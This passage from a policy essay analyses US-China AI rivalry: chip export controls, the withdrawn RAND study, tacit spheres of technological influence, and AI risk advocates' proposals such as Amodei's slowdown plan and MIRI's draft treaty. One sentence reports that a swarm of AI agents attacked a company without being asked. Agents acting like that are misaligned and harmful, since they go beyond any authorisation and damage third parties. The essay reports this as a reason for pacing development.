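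Bresnick also responds to the security dilemma. China began its drive for its own chips more than ten years ago, before the 2022 controls, and it knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. A pause in the controls does not change that, so Beijing will go on subsidising its chipmakers. This is a strong argument against expecting concessions to end the rivalry in chips, but it does not show how much the controls sped China up, which is the part of the rivalry that lighter controls might have avoided.

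Restrainers can also point out that Washington can reverse a licensing policy, and it did tighten the rules in November 2026. But stopping sales risks a new cut in mineral supplies, which may make the policy hard to reverse in practice.

### A RAND report and its withdrawal

In *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, a RAND study published in October 2025, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) tried to distinguish seeking stability from weakness. They accepted that some Chinese goals harm American interests, rejected dangerous concessions made only to ease tension, and called firmness and the search for stability "two sides of the same strategic approach". They proposed that Washington reject absolute victory as a goal and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party, and that both countries give up technologies that put the other's nuclear deterrent at risk.

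On technology, they suggested that Washington say it does not want to slow China's general economic development. Each government would warn that it would respond immediately and proportionately to interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories. Both would promise restraint in using AI for cyberattacks in peacetime, and might later plan together for a loss of control over AI systems.

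Most of these steps would hardly change the balance of power. The main exception is a proposal that the two governments agree to limit how much they undermine each other's technological progress, which would shift power if Washington applied it to chip controls. The study also found that the two governments mean different things by a stable status quo. In science and technology, Washington wants to preserve American leadership, while Beijing wants to change it.

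RAND withdrew the study after promoting it in its 16 October newsletter, *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025). The Wire, an Indian news site, wrote that the study was gone within a couple of days. On its page for the study, RAND says only that the document "has been withdrawn for further review", although two peer reviewers had read it before publication.

RAND has not publicly explained why it withdrew the study. Its general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, mentions both research standards and "other reasons" for withdrawals, so it does not show whether the problem was quality or politics. Some commentators had read the study as a sign that the American security establishment was changing its mind about China, but The Japan Times (2025) disputed that reading in November. The withdrawal is weak evidence either way, because nobody outside RAND has established who objected or to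 what.

### What Beijing did after the concessions

Beijing's conduct in 2025 gives critics their best evidence that concessions encourage China to apply more pressure. In July, after China had restricted magnet exports, Washington promised to license sales of H20 chips there. At the end of September Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In October Beijing responded with much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and the two governments suspended both measures for a year.

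China's mineral restrictions had now led the United States to change policy twice. Their effect seems to have lasted, since the Commerce Department was still holding back blacklistings in June 2026 to avoid angering Beijing. But the timing of China's October escalation supports restrainers on one point. It came just after new American controls and about three months after the H20 promise, so it looks more like retaliation than a new demand prompted by perceived American weakness.

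The evidence that Beijing's demands have grown since the truce is mixed. Medeiros reported that Trump wanted to negotiate American arms sales to Taiwan with Beijing, which has long wanted to end them. If chip talks lead to concessions on Taiwan, that would fit the pattern critics predict, although offering to discuss arms sales is different from yielding to a demand. Medeiros thinks American policy is now closer to accommodating Beijing than to Nixon's détente.

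China kept its side of the truce on rare earths for at least a year. In November 2026 it had still not reimposed the October 2025 controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen despite Washington's new data-centre rule. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the newspaper that Beijing saw Trump as its best option and needed to stop a spiral of new controls.

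Beijing had practical reasons to hold back, so its restraint is weak evidence of its long-term aims. Even a government with unlimited ambitions would want to keep the truce while it built up its own chip industry. Beijing also kept the threat of export restrictions available. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and the next deadline for extending the truce was 10 January 2027.

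The claim that concessions strengthen the rival has hardly been tested, because Beijing let so few H200s into the mainland. That is odd for a government that had used pressure to get the chips, and it suggests that Chinese officials valued their own chip industry and freedom from new American restrictions more than the H200. If so, Beijing would want an American promise not to add controls more than it wants the chips, but after the reversals of 2025 and 2026 it would have little reason to believe the promise.

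## 2025–2026: American and Chinese AI abroad, and the idea of tacit spheres

Washington and Beijing could also ease tension without exchanging promises that neither trusts. Under tacit spheres of technological influence, each government would stop trying to win over the countries that rely mainly on the other's AI stack. The two governments would sign nothing and might never mention the arrangement, so each would infer the boundary from which countries the other stopped courting. For example, American diplomats would no longer press a government that runs its services on Huawei's cloud to switch to Microsoft's, and Chinese diplomats would no longer offer cheap data centres to Japan.

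### How a tacit sphere forms

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made a widely read case for accepting spheres of influence in *The New Spheres of Influence* (2020). He defined them as regions where a great power can demand deference from other states or exert predominant control. Allison thought the whole world had become an American sphere after 1991, though American officials called spheres obsolete. He argued that because China and Russia had grown stronger, Washington would have to accept that other powers had spheres too.

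Allison's main example was Europe after the Second World War. In February 1945 the diplomat George Kennan suggested dividing the continent "frankly into spheres of influence". Charles Bohlen, an adviser to President Roosevelt, replied that a democracy could not make foreign policy that way. By 1947 he had concluded that there were "two worlds instead of one". When Soviet troops crushed reform movements in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, American presidents did not intervene, and Soviet leaders could conclude that the United States would not fight for either country.

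Spheres can form through negotiation or through "implicit bargaining", as O'Rourke and Shifrinson write in *Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence* (2022). Either way, each power must understand where its own influence ends. In *Spheres of Influence* (2015), Etzioni calls them "tacit agreements" not to dislodge each other's client states. Such agreements become clearer when someone tests them. In 1962 the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba, inside the American sphere, then withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and the secret removal of American missiles from Turkey.

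O'Rourke and Shifrinson argue that recognised spheres of influence can make war less likely. Each power knows which interests the other will defend, buffer states keep the rival armies apart, and the powers can trade influence in one place for influence in another. But Britain's concession of the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938 did not satisfy Hitler. Tacit understandings also require some trust. O'Rourke and Shifrinson think Russia demanded a written treaty against NATO expansion before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 because it no longer believed private assurances.

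Fear of nuclear war enforced the Cold War understanding. Allison writes that American presidents stayed out of the Soviet sphere because they knew nobody could win such a war. Outbidding Huawei for a data centre in Indonesia carries no comparable danger, so neither government has the same reason to hold back.

Allison also thought that spheres could extend beyond geography. America's lead in building the internet gave its intelligence agencies an exceptional ability to spy on other countries. When Washington later asked those countries not to buy 5G equipment from Huawei, one national leader remarked that American hardware would instead make it easier for the United States to spy.

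AI suppliers can gain influence in the same way, but how much depends on what they supply. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once. A chip company can refuse to sell replacements, which starts to hurt after a few years. The developer of an open-weight model has much less power, because users who have downloaded it can keep running it even if the developer's government objects. A country could therefore use Chinese open-weight models for almost everything without giving Beijing much control over its foreign policy.

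### What Washington offers

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign buyers. A package covers chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies must name their target countries and explain who will own and run the equipment. The government can then help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, though exporters still need licences for controlled chips. For example, a group could offer Kenya's health ministry a local data centre with Nvidia chips, an American cloud service and model, and software for reading X-rays.

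One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries, which rules out leaving those countries to China. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, also directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes.

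The largest deals so far are in the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years. The American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American companies. In return, the Emirates promised to do more to prevent the diversion of American technology and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates.

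Washington released the chips slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, G42's chips would use roughly 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus's capacity. Approving chips in small batches lets Washington stop sales if the Emirates breaks its promises.

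Before these deals, Winter-Levy reported his interviewees' views on building in the Gulf. Supporters of tight control pointed out that a host government with physical access to a data centre could steal models more easily, or seize the building if a breakthrough seemed close. Supporters of wide sales worried that Chinese companies would take the market first. Industry sources said this worry was one justification for Microsoft's earlier partnership with G42. Neither group proposed leaving the region to China.

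The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. It began with seven signatories and had 24 after a summit in June 2026, when the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. At the same summit, 35 countries and regions signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which covers AI cooperation more broadly.

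In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the letter warned them that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A commentary summarised by Caixin Global in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) treats the letter as sent and says Singapore received it. But Business Today's *Can't have both* described it as a leaked draft whose timing and final wording were unclear, so it is better evidence of what officials wanted than of settled policy.

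### What Beijing offers

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after Trump signed the export order. The plan proposes helping developing countries build data centres, networks and power supplies, and it supports open-source development and common technical standards. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in July 2026. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to The Express Tribune's *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?* This is a small programme, averaging 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

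Chinese companies matter more than WAICO for the spread of Chinese AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so a foreign company can run them on its own computers. American developers mostly keep their best weights private and sell access, which concentrates income and leverage in a few firms, as CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* explains. Beijing favors wide adoption abroad as well as at home, and it expects to gain influence by supplying infrastructure to much of the developing world, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

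China's AI hardware is less widely used abroad than its models. Huawei sells telecoms equipment around the world and runs cloud data centres in Riyadh and Cairo, but Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced AI chips to meet Chinese demand. Winter-Levy thought Beijing was therefore unlikely to spare many for export. For now, a country that wants a large cluster of advanced chips usually has to buy American ones, even if it would accept Chinese terms.

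### How widely each is used

Nobody publishes a reliable count of which countries rely on the American or Chinese AI stack. One of the more detailed sources is OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its data leave out developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out people who download a model and run it themselves, which has the opposite effect.

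Chip sales are also a misleading guide to where chips are used. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips operated there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the rest never entered the country. China also uses some American hardware abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that China could get a quarter of its AI compute through remote access by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The estimate does not account for the November 2026 rule.

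| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models among the six most used on OpenRouter, April 2026 | 4 | Graylin |
| Share of US firms' OpenRouter traffic going to Chinese models | About 11% before February 2026, later over 30% in a week, with a peak of 46% | AI Central |
| Members of Pax Silica, August 2026 | 24 | AI Central |
| Founding members of WAICO | 29 | Outlook India |
| China's AI compute obtained by remote access, estimate for the end of 2026 | 25% | Singh |

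AI Central links part of the growth on OpenRouter to an American order of 12 June 2026, in which BIS told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models. The suspension lasted about eighteen days, and during it Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. Price is probably at least as important, since leading Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less for the same amount of text. Some of the growth may also have come before the suspension, because the baseline dates from before February.

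### Countries that use both

Defense Priorities lists five features that have made spheres of influence stable in the past: clear boundaries, a dominant power that can exclude outsiders, smaller states that accept their position, no overlap between rival spheres, and great powers that recognise each other's spheres. The countries that matter most in AI lack several of these features.

The United Arab Emirates relies on American hardware. The Emirati company G42 agreed to give up Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the country joined Pax Silica in January 2026. But K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, drew on both spheres. It was built on Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Saudi Arabia also hedged. Winter-Levy reports that it expanded joint ventures with Alibaba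 and SenseTime and invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu while Washington was restricting Saudi chip purchases.

Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a language model for Southeast Asia, also built on Qwen. According to the Caixin Global commentary, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May 2026 that joining Pax Silica did not require it to choose between the United States and China. Singapore benefits from dealing with both countries. In April 2025 it hosted a conference on AI safety research whose final statement had 88 signatories from 11 countries. A country inside one sphere would find it harder to bring Chinese and American scientists together.

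On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI processors for a national project. The week before, BIS had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the government described the project as a private one. If Washington had been willing to leave part of the Malaysian market to China, 3,000 processors would have been an easy concession, since American companies were building far larger data centres there.

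Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. AI Central notes that the two memberships don't formally conflict, because Pax Silica covers minerals, energy and chips while WAICO covers standards, training and regulation. But an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan has some protection because it could become a major supplier of the minerals Washington wants.

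### Why models are harder to divide than chips

Governments can divide hardware because chips pass through factories, ports and licensing offices, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The Caixin Global commentary therefore predicts an uneven split, with separate chip industries and standards but software that moves freely. It calls this the worst of both arrangements because companies would pay for duplicate infrastructure and neither government would get the security it wanted.

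Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026), in *The Great Divide*, are more pessimistic. They think the American and Chinese AI stacks are becoming incompatible and that governments and companies may have to choose between them. Incompatibility is more likely for chips and the software that runs on them than for models, which developers can adapt to different chips with some work.

Chinese models also have users in the United States, so a boundary around them would not follow national borders. In July 2026, 179 American startups asked the White House to preserve their access to Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a separate letter defending open models in general. Amodei called for tighter restrictions because he thought Chinese models could help an adversary gain military superiority or help people carry out biological and cyber attacks. Singh reports that Chinese developers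 fear Washington will restrict or ban their models.

The spread of Chinese open models shows that Washington cannot close a market to them, but not that it has tacitly accepted a Chinese sphere of influence. O'Rourke and Shifrinson define spheres partly by what rivals are "unwilling or unable" to challenge, and Washington's limited ability to stop downloads fits that part of the definition. However, they also require the dominant power to shape the smaller states' foreign policy, and open models do not give Beijing that power.

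### The November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule gives Washington more control over who owns advanced American chips in four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. American companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not need the new licence if they report their shipments, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*. Local companies will therefore find it harder to own these chips than to rent them from an American cloud provider.

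Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies from Singapore, said the burden would also fall on telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. He expected new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. The region could come to rely more on American cloud providers, or lose some investment if companies build elsewhere.

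The rule does not amount to a tacit division of spheres, which would require American restraint towards countries in China's sphere and Chinese acceptance of the arrangement. Washington has offered no such restraint, and Beijing has promised countermeasures. The rule could still be read as a power policing its own sphere, because it excludes a rival from countries that depend on American chips. Brazil fits this reading well, since O'Rourke and Shifrinson trace an American sphere in the Western Hemisphere back to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, which warned European powers off the Americas. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) could not establish how many shipments there the rule would affect.

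The countries have cooperated without accepting a subordinate role. Wong offered to help with American checks on chips in Singapore but said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told its operators to comply.

### What a division would cost

Under tacit spheres, Washington would have to drop the export programme's aim of displacing Chinese technology and let some countries adopt Huawei's chips. It would also have to tolerate Chinese standards in those countries and whatever surveillance systems their governments bought. The arrangement would undermine the chip controls if Chinese developers could rent American chips there, so Washington would probably insist on an exception that Beijing would resent.

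Under tacit spheres, Beijing would have to stop courting American partners and stop presenting WAICO as a body for the whole world. It would also have to persuade Chinese companies to forgo customers in rich countries, or to publish fewer open models, which would weaken its best means of competing abroad. In *A stronger China has no reason to seek a sphere of influence* (2020), a reply to Allison, Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University denied that China needed any sphere. He thought East Asia was the only plausible place for one, because Russia dominated Central Asia and India dominated South Asia.

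Third countries would lose the ability to play suppliers off against each other. A company in the American sphere that now spends $1 million a year on a Chinese model would pay between $2.5 million and $10 million for a top American one, by AI Central's price range. A country in the Chinese sphere would save that money but might lose access to the best chips and models. With only one supplier, a government in either sphere would have less protection against price increases or a cutoff like the one Washington imposed on foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

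Building domestic alternatives would only partly help. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) notes that countries from India to Brazil have built their own digital identity and payment systems for a fraction of what richer countries paid. Advanced AI needs far more capital and imported hardware, so few governments could repeat this success with a complete AI stack.

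### Who defends the idea

It is hard to find anyone who openly proposes dividing the world's AI markets. Defenders of spheres of influence write about territory and alliances. Brookings' *Defending the Defensible* notes that Washington rarely challenged the Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe during the Cold War and began to reject the idea of spheres only afterwards. Allison mentions 5G but does not suggest leaving any country to Huawei. O'Rourke and Shifrinson say they are weighing the costs and benefits of spheres, not advocating them.

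Lang and colleagues and the Caixin Global commentary predict some kind of split, but neither recommends one. Critics of accommodation infer that equality with China would mean conceding it a sphere of influence, as The Diplomat argued against White's plan in 2012. The inference is reasonable for White, whose concert gave China a larger role in Asia, but not for every advocate of parity. Someone can accept that Chinese models are as good as American ones and still want American companies to compete for every customer.

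In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) gives a reason to contest these markets even if leaving them alone would reduce tension. Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values", and Chinese "smart city" projects export surveillance systems. He thinks Americans were wrong to assume that the internet would spread freedom by itself, since Beijing turned it into a tool of censorship. He wants Washington to promote democratic AI deliberately, though he admits that American products may already weaken democratic values more than they support them.

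His concern applies less to open models than to complete systems. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions Beijing censors. A foreign government that downloads a Chinese model can do the same if it has the skill and wants to. It has much less freedom to change a surveillance network that a Chinese company built and maintains, and it may not want to if it bought the network to watch its own citizens.

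## 2022–2026: how AI risk advocates received the restraint proposals

Restrainers and many AI risk advocates both oppose a race with China, but for different reasons. Lonergan and Jensen think Washington can live with a strong Chinese AI industry because nuclear deterrence limits the harm a rival could do. AI risk advocates worry about systems that nobody can control, whoever builds them. Rough parity does little to address that worry, because two equal countries could both build such a system. Tacit spheres of influence would leave laboratories in both countries working as fast as before. AI risk advocates therefore tend to judge each proposal by whether it would slow dangerous development or help anyone check it, and they disagree most about chips.

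### Why compute is easier to govern

The standard account of compute governance is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Several of its authors worked at OpenAI. They compared compute with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and found four reasons why governments can control it more easily:

- Officials can detect it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and the data centres that house them use too much electricity to hide easily.
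- Suppliers can withhold it. A company can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can stop a rival from using an algorithm it has already read about.
- Inspectors can count it. The number and type of chips set a ceiling on how much calculation a developer can do.
- Few companies make it. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, the supply depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits.

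A government could use these properties to see who is training large models, to steer chips towards useful projects, or to enforce a rule by cutting off anyone who breaks it. Sastry and colleagues also warned that better algorithms weaken any fixed limit, that a small model trained on biological data might be dangerous without using much compute, and that governments could abuse the power to decide who gets chips. The paper therefore recommended leaving small-scale computing out of the rules.

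### Triolo's objection

Triolo accepts the original worry about misuse but thinks Washington applied it to the wrong target. In his essay for The Cairo Review, he traces the policy to AI safety research and to the belief among Washington officials that the United States should use its control of key technologies against rivals. The research included a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

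Triolo describes several ways this harmed safety. American blacklists made it harder for Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. Leading American laboratories became more secretive and worked more closely with their government, so outsiders could not tell how close anyone was to AGI. He also fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there.

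His remedies include bringing Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, the American labs' industry safety body, and making open model weights the ultimate goal of regulation. Many AI risk advocates would accept the first but reject the second, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

The record only partly supports Triolo's claim that the controls blocked cooperation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, thirteen months after the first chip controls, and joined the Geneva talks the following May. But these contacts produced no joint technical work, and the controls were one of the disputes in Geneva. Triolo doesn't want to abolish all the controls. In an Asia Society essay, he called export controls an important tool that needs clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with the industry.

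### Keeping the lead to buy time

Amodei's argument for chip controls changed over twenty months. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was mainly about military power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such systems, and he thought China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while.

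He thought smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but not millions, because they could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. Legal sales have no such limit, and by May 2026 exporters had applied to sell China millions of chips, the scale he had warned about.

A few months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that a lead could give developers time for safety work. A country with a clear lead, he wrote, could use part of it to finish research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before building the most powerful systems. He hoped this research would let developers find dangerous tendencies before they caused harm, and he argued that well-enforced chip controls could provide a lead of a year or two. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he grouped chip controls with transparency laws as measures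 that "preserve optionality", meaning they kept choices open while the evidence of danger was still uncertain.

By September 2026 he wanted developers to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

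1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side could verify.

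Amodei wanted to keep the lead while this happened. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", almost exactly Sullivan's phrase from 2022.

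The American lead may be too short for this plan. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from about two to eight months. If only American companies slowed down for a year, they would probably lose their whole lead. The plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, either because it lacks chips or because it has agreed to.

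Judging by Amodei's own figures, chip controls can delay China's progress to a dangerous level of AI ability but not prevent it. In January 2025 he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the resources, which is roughly China's share of compute relative to the United States, could afford the same model about 17 months later (log 7 ÷ log 4 = 1.4 years). The measured gaps between American and Chinese models are shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers copy methods and train on American models' answers.

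Delay could still be valuable if developers used it well. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports Amodei up to a point, though chip controls may also add to the enmity that, in the model, makes teams less careful. Under his strategy, Washington would have to stay ahead while holding back, and Beijing would have to negotiate limits with a rival trying to keep it behind.

### A halt that both countries can check

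Other AI risk advocates think no lead would be safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the training of more capable general models until researchers knew how to build them safely. People could keep using existing AI applications.

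The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. Smaller runs above 10²² calculations would need monitoring. To make this enforceable, members would have to move any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities where inspectors could watch it.

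An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on cluster size is small because a cheater with a cluster just below it could do little harm quickly. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so three of the eight-chip H200 servers on sale in China would cross the limit.

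The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Counting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers do more with less compute. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the research ban, since an algorithm can exist in a few researchers' heads. MIRI admitted that governments did not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

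Washington would have to stop its companies from training new models in a field they lead, and Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and chip factories. China accepts international inspection of its civilian chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has never agreed to anything close to this on AI.

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, reached a similar conclusion in his 2025 essay *Contain and Verify*, which considers what happens after one country wins. He argued that being first is not enough, because a Chinese AI that could disrupt American nuclear command only a small percentage of the time would be dangerous even if an American system could disrupt China's command more reliably. The United States would therefore need China never to reach certain levels of AI ability, and China would want the same of the United States.

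Adler called this mutual containment. Each government would have to verify that the other had stopped, and he warned that few people had studied how to do that. He also thought China might yield only to an overwhelming American lead, which the United States might never achieve. His argument counts against rough parity if parity means that both countries have such systems. It also counts against relying on a lead, because the country that is behind can later build systems that are just as dangerous.

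### Rejecting the race itself

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the dominance doctrine's assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating. Their argument starts from two premises. The first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, a race brings three dangers:

- A rival that saw the United States about to gain such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.
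- Hurried developers would be more likely to lose control of the system.
- If the United States won and kept control, whoever commanded the system could overwhelm the courts, Congress and voters.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the competition is a trust dilemma, the structure that Graylin called a stag hunt. Each government prefers mutual restraint to a race, provided it can verify the other's restraint. Unlike Lonergan and Jensen's case for restraint, this argument can persuade a reader who firmly believes that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence.

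The argument does not cover governments that doubt its premises. Evidence that Beijing is not racing towards AGI makes a Chinese first strike seem less likely, so an American project looks less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman suggest. But it also makes a Chinese breakthrough seem less likely, which removes much of Washington's reason to hurry.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI. The Chinese government has also not tried to concentrate the country's chips in one project, as a state-led sprint would require. Its latest five-year plan, however, does mention exploring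 paths to general AI.

The article includes one report of harm from race rhetoric. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it describes a plausible way for American policy to weaken the Chinese officials and scientists whom AI risk advocates need.

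### Chips for safety, or safety without a bargain

Washington could also offer China chips in return for safety commitments. Triolo's idea of lighter controls on inference hardware is a mild version of this. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, prefer a threat to an offer. They think China will not sign a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal in which both countries slow down. Chips and chipmaking equipment are the obvious supplies to throttle.

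If Washington offers chips first, Beijing can keep them and break its promise. Threatening to cut supplies avoids that risk because Washington gives nothing away if Beijing refuses, though the threat may provoke new restrictions on rare earths. A threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would lift the pressure after a deal, and the policy reversals since 2025 make that harder to believe.

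Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the value of what Washington is offering. It mainly criticizes the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. Chip controls are becoming less effective because smugglers evade the rules, developers such as DeepSeek get more out of each chip, and countries benefit from using small models widely. Chatham House recommends adding limits on training compute, controls on who can query powerful models, and identity checks on cloud customers.

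Amodei had already answered the point about efficiency by arguing that when developers find a way to halve the cost of training, they spend the same money and get a better model. American companies can use the same techniques as DeepSeek with far more chips, so chips still matter for staying ahead. But they matter less for stopping China from reaching a given level of ability, which becomes affordable sooner or later. Chips therefore give a government less leverage when it bargains over dangerous abilities than when it bargains over who leads.

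The 2018 law that authorises American export controls also poses a legal problem, because it limits them to national security and certain foreign policy aims, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. The paper adds that the controls "were never treated as bargaining chips". "Never" is too strong, because Nixon licensed equipment for the Kama River plant partly to reward Soviet behaviour. Washington could still defend a chips-for-safety deal more easily than a chips-for-magnets deal, since safer Chinese AI would serve American security.

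Sheehan (2026) rejects the trade most firmly, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would make its own AI safer to protect its own country, whatever the other did. The two governments would meet to share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control, and warnings about new threats. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required.

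Sheehan wants these meetings to build confidence in the other side's competence, without requiring trust in its intentions. An American expert cannot verify a Chinese official's claim to take a risk seriously, but can usually tell from a detailed conversation about tests whether the other side has thought hard about them. Each government can then better predict what the other will do, and has less reason to assume that its rival is ignoring safety in order to win.

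He opposes exchanging safety measures for chips because safety requires sustained effort, and a government that acts only to get a concession will do the work badly. If Chinese officials want only the concession, he thinks the Americans should walk away. His reasoning is convincing for research and testing, which a reluctant laboratory can do carelessly without anyone noticing. It is weaker for limits that inspectors can check, because they can count the chips in a data centre whether or not its owner cares about safety. A deal that gave inspectors access could therefore work with an unwilling partner.

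Safety in parallel is the programme closest to what governments have already accepted, and it would require little of either the United States or China. It would not stop a race, and Sheehan says it may prove insufficient.

### Whether to sell chips before an agreement

Advocates of a verified halt need to know where the chips are. There are fears that selling China large numbers now would make a later agreement impossible to check, but also that refusing to sell would leave Beijing with no reason to sign one. In KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how Beijing would view safety cooperation if Washington was also denying it advanced compute.

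Chinese developers use chips from several sources, including legal sales, and an inspector would know different things about the chips from each source.

| Chips | Record an inspector could start from | Main gap |
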